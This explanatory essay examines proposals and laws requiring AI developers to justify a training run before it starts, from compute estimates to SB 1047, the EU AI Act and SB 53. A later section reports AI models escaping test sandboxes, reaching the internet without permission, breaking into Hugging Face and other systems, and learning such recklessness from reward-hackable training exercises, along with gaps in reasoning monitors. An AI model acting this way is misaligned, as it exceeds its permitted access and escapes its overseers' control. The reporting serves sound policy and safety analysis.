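# Requiring AI developers to justify a training run before it starts

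## What would a developer write down before a training run?

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a very large collection of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that uses data to set or adjust those numbers. Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and governments have begun to ask the companies that do this for written accounts of their models. Most of these documents are due when a developer is about to release the model to people outside the company. An advance justification is a written statement of a model's purposes, data sources and risks that the developer completes before the training run starts.

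What such a statement could contain depends on how much a developer has decided, and found out, by that date.

### From plan to release

Developing a model first requires money and computing hardware. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The size of a single training run is measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

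A developer can estimate this number before the run. For many large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Suppose a company plans a model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak they reach in practice. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips reach half of that, 30,000 of them would need about 47 days for this run. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, a plausible range for a closely related chip,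 the bill would be between $50 million and $100 million.

Before committing that much, developers test their methods on small runs and extrapolate. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a company that builds AI for writing code, described four such runs, which used roughly 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Magic measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen, fitted a curve to the results (a "scaling law") and extended the curve to runs larger than any Magic had done.

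Experiments of this kind, along with generating artificial training data and training models that are never released, use most of the computing budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. It puts the share at 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but they all suggest that a developer about to start a big run has already done a lot of training. A rule that requires a document "before training" therefore has to specify which training. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run, after the smaller experiments, and the natural time for an advance justification is just before that run.

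Pre-training is the first large run, the one that builds general abilities. By then the developer has collected, cleaned and filtered the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, says the run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards it for good answers, alternating between training and tests until the results are satisfactory. The report also notes that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from bigger models alone. So a document written before pre-training describes a model that will still change a good deal afterward.

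Developers often use a model internally before releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" and OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used the coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis updated in 2026, OpenAI also appears to have used GPT-5.5 internally before its public release, and Anthropic appears to have done the same with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Safety testing overlaps with this internal use and intensifies towards release.

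The dates for Google's Gemini 4 show the sequence. On 21 July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, a post about three smaller models, mentioned in one sentence that the company had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4". The sentence gave no purposes, data sources or risks. On 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* a model that would be "rolling out soon", and on 13 October a second post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced that it was open to everyone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, has chapters on safeguards, outside testing, and misuse for weapons and cyberattacks.

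That report is release-stage documentation. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also requires documentation at this late stage. Before releasing such a model, a developer must publish a transparency report covering its capabilities, its intended uses and the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* An advance justification for Gemini 4 would have been due no later than 21 July, twelve weeks before general release.

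### Purposes, data sources and risks

For the imagined model with 500 billion weights, each of the three parts might contain a sentence like one of these.

- Purposes: *The model will write and repair software for business customers and, once pre-training ends, for our own research staff; we do not intend it for designing laboratory experiments.*
- Data sources: *We will train on filtered public web pages, licensed books, openly licensed code and text generated by our previous model, and we have removed files of viral genome sequences.*
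- Risk analysis: *Trial runs suggest that the model will find software vulnerabilities better than its predecessor does, so we will test for this three times during pre-training and stop if it crosses our threshold before the security upgrade is finished.*

These sentences make different kinds of claim, which a reader would check in different ways. The data entry mostly reports work already done, and an auditor with access to the files could confirm it the same day. The purposes entry states an intention, which the company may drop once it sees what the model is good at. The risk entry contains a forecast, which may turn out wrong through nobody's fault, and a promise to run three tests and follow a stopping rule. The company can keep or break that promise whether or not the forecast is right. Much of the value of writing the document early would come from the promise, because the company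 makes it before spending the $50 million.

### Belfield's list

The most detailed proposal for what to share at this point is *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. It lists eight kinds of information that companies might share to keep a promise sixteen of them made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. They promised to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, and to be open about how they did so.

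| Information | Who would see it |
|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates of the run | Left open |
| Expected training compute | Left open |
| Description of the pre-training data, such as how much biological sequence data it contains and what protects it from tampering | Left open |
| Expected capability level, and whether it comes near a risk threshold | Left open |
| How the company will watch for new abilities and risks during the run | The public, minus details that would expose security weaknesses |
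| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Left open; governments only where publicity would add risk |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Full details for governments only; for the public, a short statement that security is sufficient |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | The public |

Belfield is firm about the last two rows and fairly clear about monitoring. On the first four, the paper lists the commercial harm and the public benefit, notes that these "must be weighed against one another", and leaves the weighing to others. Competitors would most like to know the dates, compute, data and expected ability, but outsiders need the same information to check the company's account, since each figure constrains the others. If the imagined company declared 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but booked 30,000 chips for 47 days, somebody could ask what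 the other two-thirds of the capacity was for. Governments could run that check on confidential figures, so much of the benefit would remain without publication, but schools, employers and independent researchers would lose the chance to prepare.

The list covers data and risk in some detail, but it has no entry for the model's intended uses. Companies do state these when they release a model, as SB 53 requires, so the question itself makes sense. Belfield may have seen little to gain from asking it before training a general-purpose model.

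Belfield also argues that sharing would be a light burden because companies "will already hold all of the information". This is hard to dispute for dates, compute and location. The EU's AI Act relies on the same fact, with a recital, quoted by the European Commission, saying that training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". The argument is weaker for predicted abilities and risks, because Belfield reasons that companies *should* have such predictions if they are keeping their Seoul promises, which doesn't show that they have them.

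Developers already schedule and budget their large training runs, and some of what an advance justification would contain must exist in spreadsheets and internal memos. The dispute is over what form this material should take, who should read it, and what should happen if the reader is not satisfied.

### Four strengths of requirement

In the mildest version, the developer writes the document, dates it and keeps it on file, and an authority may ask for it later. The AI Act already treats some technical documentation this way, though it doesn't require the documentation to be written before training. A private record takes little work and reveals nothing to competitors. Writing it could make colleagues settle questions they would otherwise leave vague, and after an accident an investigator could compare it with what the company did. But no outsider reads it at the time, so a company that expects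 the authority never to ask for it can write a document with no substance, or wait until after training to write one.

A developer that must notify a regulator has to write for an outside reader and meet a deadline. Belfield's main arguments for early sharing apply here: government testers can reserve staff for the month when training ends, and security agencies can help protect the cluster from theft and sabotage. But a notice can contain very little. The AI Act requires one when a planned run will pass a set amount of compute, and the Commission asks mainly for the estimated figure and how the company arrived at it. Officials would need time and skill to read a fuller notice, and even then they may have no power to act on what they learn.

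Anyone can read a published commitment, including customers, journalists and the company's own staff. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law requires something close to this, a framework that large developers must publish each year describing how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. That framework covers the company's general practice, whereas a published advance justification would cover one run. Publication lets the public see a broken promise even if no regulator notices it, but it also creates the largest problem with secrecy. Charnock and colleagues count "knowledge of a new pre-training run well before release" among the sensitive facts that disclosure could hand to competitors, and they warn that news of a large shift of compute towards internal use could push rivals to speed up their own research. They suggest giving sensitive details to auditors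 and regulators first and publishing after a delay. A company that knows the public will hold it to its exact wording also has good reason to write commitments it cannot break.

Under an approval rule, a run cannot start until someone else agrees to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketched a path towards such a rule. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs, and later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like the safety cases required for nuclear power plants. In time they might need permission, as the organisers of rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments do. Only an approval rule can prevent a dangerous run outright, and it makes the developer responsible for persuading the approver. It is also the hardest rule to apply well, because the approver must judge a model that does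 not exist yet, and will sometimes refuse a harmless one.

Waiting to train the imagined model would also tie up chips that rent for $1 million to $2 million a day, less whatever the company saved by moving other work onto them. Denain and Wu's figures suggest it would usually have plenty of experiments to move. Belfield argues that since companies assess risks anyway, doing it to a good standard and sharing the result with a government "would not represent a significant additional burden". That is persuasive about handing over a document, but it leaves out the cost of waiting for an answer or being refused.

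## What do laws and proposals require before training today?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States, China or South Korea requires developers to get approval before a training run. The EU requires a brief notification about compute. The most serious attempt to require more was SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. Legislators had amended the bill several times in five months, mostly in ways that reduced what developers would have had to do before training.

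### SB 1047 as first drafted

As of March 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to others that could be expected to perform as well. Its main requirement, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), was that a developer decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications.

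Under the bill, a model had a hazardous capability if it made certain harms significantly easier to cause than they would otherwise have been. These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or conduct by the model itself that would be criminal if a human did it.

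A developer that could make the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and explain the basis for it. A developer that couldn't had to adopt safeguards before training, including protection against theft of the model, the ability to shut it down, and a written safety and security protocol that specified how the developer would test the model. When training ended, the developer had to run the tests and see whether it could now make the determination.

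A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22". It argued that a developer has to train a model to test it, but the bill prohibited training before the developer knew the test result. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the coalition had misread the text, which only required the developer to determine whether it could rule out the hazards. A developer that could not rule them out could adopt the safeguards and go ahead with training. The committee expected most developers to take this second route.

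I think the committee was right about the certificate, but its reply left out another provision that appears in its own summary of the bill. A developer on the second route could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. So the March version could have stopped a run, but the developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing anyone's agreement.

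The threat of perjury was also limited. A developer that made a good-faith error counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

### Why legislators narrowed it

By June the certificate was being removed from the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a version in which every developer of a covered model would write a protocol before training, then assess the model's risks after training and before using or releasing it. The definition of a covered model now included a cost of more than $100 million as well as the compute threshold. Dropping the certificate changed little in practice, since few developers were likely to swear that an untrained model was harmless.

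The June protocol was still demanding. It had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and identify specific tests that would be enough to provide it. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

Anthropic, which would have had to comply, objected in a letter of 23 July (Anthropic, 2024). It supported having companies write and publish protocols, but opposed "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company over an inadequate protocol before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices in AI safety, so a state agency could easily lock in the wrong ones. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety framework and still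 found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

Anthropic proposed that the state should require companies to publish a protocol but let them decide what it contains. The state would punish a company only for failing to publish or implement its protocol, making false statements about it, or causing an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, a court could consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the company was liable. This would give companies a reason to write good protocols without requiring officials to judge them in advance. But it would rely heavily on the fear of a lawsuit, which is a weaker incentive when the possible damage is much larger than the company could pay for.

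In one of its smaller requests, Anthropic said it was impractical to describe before training, comprehensively and reproducibly, all the tests it would run before release, because training might take months. That is a good reason not to require a complete list, but a weaker reason not to require any tests to be listed, since a developer could name the few it already knew it would run and add others later.

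Other opponents had broader objections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. Silicon Valley companies, including OpenAI, also resisted it, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's suggestions in August. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments removed the references to perjury and dropped the planned Frontier Model Division. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would record their specific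 tests before release instead of before training because, Calvin wrote, "it might not be possible to specify tests upfront".

That last change probably weakened the bill more than the loss of the certificate did. A named test is one of the few things in an advance justification that an outsider can later check, by finding out whether the company ran it.

### What the final version required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), still put a substantial document before the start of training. Section 22603(a) required a developer to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the capability for a prompt full shutdown, and implement a written protocol that would:

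- specify protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care;
- identify a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down;
- state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them;
- explain how the developer could change the protocol.

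The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, send it to the Attorney General and name senior staff responsible for compliance. If it changed the protocol materially, it had 30 days to publish the new version, and it had to keep dated records of every revision. An investigator could therefore have compared the developer's promises before training with those at release.

After training, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It had to do this before releasing the model or using it internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company couldn't use an unassessed model to write its own software. From 2026 the developer would also have needed a yearly independent audit.

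Of the three parts of an advance justification, the bill dealt almost entirely with risk. Developers did not have to state in the protocol what the model was for or what data it would learn from. The bill addressed purpose mainly in a separate section on computing clusters, which required operators to ask large customers for their business purpose and assess whether those customers intended to train a covered model.

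Developers would have faced little enforcement before any harm occurred. A developer that never wrote a protocol would have owed no civil penalty if its model had not harmed or threatened anyone. The Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction, but Calvin notes that California courts grant these only for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. If harm followed, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million on a $100 million run.

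The bill also would not have covered the hypothetical model with 500 billion weights. Training that model would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold, and would cost between $50 million and $100 million, which does not exceed the cost threshold.

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the governor on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the compliance burden. It still worried that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred and that the rules for auditors were ambiguous.

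Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected to its thresholds based on cost and computation, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and did not object to requiring them before training. The veto is therefore poor evidence that the bill failed because its requirements applied before training, although that timing had plainly caused trouble during drafting.

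### The EU's notice

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Article 52 requires the provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

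In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets this duty as starting before training. It tells companies to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run and to notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. If the estimate is lower, they should keep tracking their compute in case it passes that threshold later. The notice should give the estimate to two significant figures, though it may be off by up to 30%.

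The notice for the imagined model would mainly consist of its estimated training compute, 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an explanation of how the provider calculated it. The provider does not have to describe the model's purposes, data or dangers. A company that settles its compute budget more than two weeks before the run, as most presumably do, has to notify before training starts, but one that finishes its estimate on the morning of the run could notify as late as two weeks into training.

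Under EU rules, the document that most resembles an advance justification is an optional application for an exemption. A provider applies by adding to its notice an argument that its model passes the threshold without presenting systemic risk. The Commission says the provider should support this argument with what it knows about the model's anticipated capabilities, such as benchmark results forecast from scaling analyses. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the architecture, the number of training examples and how it selected the data. The provider cannot rely on planned safeguards, because a model that needs safeguards still presents the risk. The provider's obligations continue while the Commission considers the application.

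Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life cycle, with more thorough work "before key decisions". Because the Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of that life cycle, these duties can apply during training. At a steady pace, the imagined run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about eight days, and the duties would then apply to a model with five or six weeks of pre-training left.

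A company could dispute that the Act applies this early. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission accepts that its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### When the Code of Practice requires more

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes how companies can meet the duties for systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information, since it will know less about how they comply.

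A signatory must have a Safety and Security Framework, its version of a frontier safety framework. The framework must define risk levels for each kind of danger, describe the protections each level requires, and estimate when a model will exceed the highest level the company's existing models have reached. It must also set "trigger points", such as an amount of training compute, at which the company will run quick tests. SB 1047 would have required similar commitments before training.

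The signatory can confirm the framework later, but must do so within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. If the company behind the imagined model had no framework and notified the Commission on day 14 of its 47-day run, it could wait until day 42 to confirm one. The leading developers already have frameworks, so this delay matters mostly for newcomers. But a framework describes how a company handles its models in general, and the company need not write anything new about the particular model it is about to train.

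The full risk assessment comes later still, before the model goes on the market. The signatory then sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which describes the training method and data, the expected uses, and the reasons the risks are acceptable. The report contains most of what an advance justification would, but the company writes it after the model is finished.

Under one measure in the Code (Samwald et al.), signatories agree to proceed with a model's *development*, as well as its release, only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Read literally, this would require a judgment before training continues, and perhaps before it begins. However, the Code requires the full process only before the model is placed on the market and when certain later changes occur, so it doesn't specify that a judgment must be made at the start of the run. A company could comply by running quick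 tests at trigger points it chose and continuing to train unless they showed a problem.

The Model Report must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ from current ones, and what new safeguards the company plans for them. A report on one model could therefore include a rough early description of its successor. The AI Office would probably learn more about upcoming models from this section than from the compute notice, although signatories submit the outline on the understanding that their plans may change.

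Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties to assess risks, protect their models and report incidents. Mätzler infers that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether the rules apply to them, drafted their documents, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be best placed to report a large run that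 a company has not declared.

### The United States after SB 1047

The federal government had its own reporting rule for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold later used in SB 1047. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the reports would cover the models' training and development, their security, who held the weights, and performance test results. The order also covered planned training, so it worked partly as advance notice, but it didn't require companies to justify their plans.

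On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that required notice before training. A federal order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but it does not restore the notice requirement. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development, but Congress has not passed it.

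California tried again with SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a transparency report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) contrasted a July 2025 draft with the earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required protocols before training and the ability to shut a model down. The draft required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, but set no standard that their explanations had to meet. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised its use of "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous attempt.

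The start of training still mattered in the draft, which defined a "large developer" as one that had trained, *or initiated the training of*, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Starting a big enough run could therefore bring a company under the law, but the company did not have to publish anything about that run before starting it. An established developer would already have a general protocol online when it began its next model, but a newcomer would become subject to the rules only when its first large run began.

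The draft was also less strict than SB 1047 about internal use. It let a company set its own schedule for publishing assessments of the risk from using its own model internally, rather than requiring an assessment before that use.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it does not require developers to complete a document before they start a training run.

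### China and South Korea

China regulates generative AI mainly when companies offer it to the public. Its 2023 interim measures require providers of services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures also require developers to train on data from lawful sources, but they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China.

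South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks across the model's life cycle and to report the results to the government. The threshold counts compute already used, so the duty arises during or after a large run.

### Belfield's path to approval

The most developed plan for going further is Belfield's, written in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025. Its three steps are notice, risk assessment and permission, and Belfield treats each as a natural extension of the one before. The risk assessment would include evidence about the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing. Independent assessors could comment on the assessment, or auditors could carry it out themselves.

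Belfield would base these requirements on compute, which is a crude proxy for danger, because governments often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it. Belfield expected the burden to fall on only a few companies, each doing a run of this size once or twice a year. To enforce the rule, a government could restrict access to advanced chips. Auditors could receive usage reports from the largest data centers and might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared run.

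Belfield acknowledges that the plan depends on compute remaining the main source of progress. The case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training across many sites, let companies build dangerous models with less concentrated hardware.

Events since 2024 also give reason to doubt that each step leads to the next. Belfield expected early rules to create pressure "for closing loopholes, harmonising standards and preventing free-riding". In the United States, the federal notice requirement ended within four months of the paper's date, and California's second bill dropped the pre-training duties in its first. The EU has kept its notice requirement and can now enforce it, but the Code does not call for the full risk assessment until shortly before release. Requiring permission to train would take a new political decision in either place, and seems unlikely to develop from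 the existing requirements.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Before or at the start of training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Compute estimate; notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Framework within four weeks of the notice; full assessment and Model Report before release |
| SB 1047, March 2024 draft | Superseded | Certificate under penalty of perjury that hazards can be ruled out, or safeguards and a protocol | Tests after training |
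| SB 1047, final version | Vetoed in September 2024 | Published protocol, shutdown capability and security | Risk assessment before use or release; yearly audit |
| California SB 53 | In force | Nothing about the particular run | Published framework; transparency report by release |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Nothing about the particular run | Published framework; incident reports |
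| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Report on planned training above 10²⁶ FLOP | Continuing reports, including test results |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Nothing | Government access up to 30 days before release |
| China's interim measures | In force | Lawful data sources, with no document due | Security assessment and algorithm filing for some public services |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | Nothing | Risk assessment and reduction, with results reported to the government |
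| Belfield's path | Proposal | Notice, then a risk assessment, then approval | Independent tests, and possibly approval of release |

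## What could justification before training achieve that justification before release cannot?

Under most current laws, developers document a model when it is nearly finished. Supporters of earlier justification argue that models can cause harm before release, that a finished model is hard to refuse, that companies can bend standards they set late, and that governments need time to prepare. Some of these arguments are stronger than others, and some support a check before testing better than a check before training.

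### Harm before release

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that somebody could steal a model's weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals nobody gave it while staff are still training or using it. A justification required only before release could come too late to prevent these harms.

Theft is the clearest reason to act before training. A company can end the danger from customer or internal use of a model by stopping that use, but once the weights exist, a thief can take them even if the company never runs the model again. Good security also takes months to build. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in early April 2026 the company decided its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its Mythos model was now capable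 enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Mythos Preview already existed in some form by then, since its reinforcement learning (the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers) was running in February. If Anthropic had been required to show before training that its security would suit the expected model, it would have had to address the problem before there were weights to steal, provided that it could predict roughly how capable the model would be.

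The other dangers became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never intended to release, so a requirement to justify release would never have applied to it. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in either, because developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Even the final version of SB 1047, which called for a risk assessment before internal use, made an exception for evaluation.

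A document written before training would probably not have exposed the flaws that the models exploited, because OpenAI had tested the environment and nobody there knew about them. The document might have exposed a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning during many training runs, but did not run it on this evaluation. If staff had needed to list where the software would run, somebody might have asked about the evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, although hindsight may make that estimate too optimistic.

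A rule to pause training whenever a model gained unapproved internet access might have helped more, because it would have applied about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The behavior began in training runs in May, and late that month an OpenAI team saw a model reach the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI has since adopted a similar policy and expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But a company can write such a rule once for all its runs, and the rule would have worked in May only if the team had followed it.

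The Anthropic cases give weaker support for requiring a document before training. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside organization's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Nobody describing the models' purposes, data and risks before training could have known about this mistake. A check of the connection before each test would have found it, and Anthropic now asks its outside testers to make that check. In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access. The useful document in that case would have been a plan for the test that set out which systems the model could touch and who would watch it.

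Anthropic suspects, though, that its models learned some of this recklessness from flawed training exercises that rewarded cheating. To investigate, it trained a model on 80 such exercises. In simulations, that model broke out of its environment and attacked other systems, while the company's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its exercises for about a month in April, flagged problems in more than 10% of them, and required staff to re-certify each repaired exercise before another run could use it. This was a small advance justification that the company imposed on itself. However, human reviewers dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed exercises stayed in training longer than they should have.

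A model can be more dangerous during testing than after release. In both companies' tests, staff had removed safeguards that protect released models, in order to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic wrote in September that its production safeguards would have added a layer of defense that was missing in its incidents.

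None of this shows that the check has to come before training. At minimum, METR asks companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose keeping independent evaluators inside the company continuously, with access like an employee's. In a trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. An evaluator like that can examine the real model and the real safeguards, which is a big advantage over relying on a document written months earlier. The arrangement is less effective against theft, because an evaluator who arrives after training may find weak security around weights that already exist. METR therefore also wants companies to forecast what a model will be able to do and to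 avoid developing models their safeguards cannot handle.

### Money already spent

In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building an experimental reactor near Detroit before anyone had established that it could run safely. The commission expected research to resolve the safety question before the reactor was finished. Labor unions sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio & Machine Workers* (1961).

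The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company, holding that Congress had planned a step-by-step procedure and that the commission would still have to make a positive safety finding before the reactor could operate. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, writing that once a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that an agency would not want the blame for a useless plant. The reactor got its operating license, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted. The accident doesn't prove that the reactor was licensed because of momentum, but it helps explain why people still make Douglas's argument.

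The same argument applies to AI if spending on a training run makes the company less willing to abandon the model and the regulator less willing to refuse it. The training cost alone has a fairly small effect on a rational company. Suppose the imagined model will cost $75 million to train and bring in $1 billion, and the company must pay for any harm it causes. Before training, the company should go ahead if it expects the harm to cost less than $925 million. After training, the $75 million is already spent, so the company should release the model if it expects the harm to cost less than $1 billion. The timing changes the decision only if the expected harm is between $925 million and $1 billion.

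Other pressures probably matter more, such as promises to customers, a rival's launch, or staff's reluctance to throw away their work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing most risk management before the final training run, partly to avoid the pressure of release deadlines. But by the day before training, a developer has already leased the chips and paid for months of experiments, so much of the pressure to go ahead builds up before the run starts.

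#### Reactors that never opened

Nuclear plants offer a test of whether a regulator can still refuse permission after a project is built. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the traditional procedure, in which a company needed one permit to build a plant and a second to operate it. For the first, the commission requires a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report and financial information.

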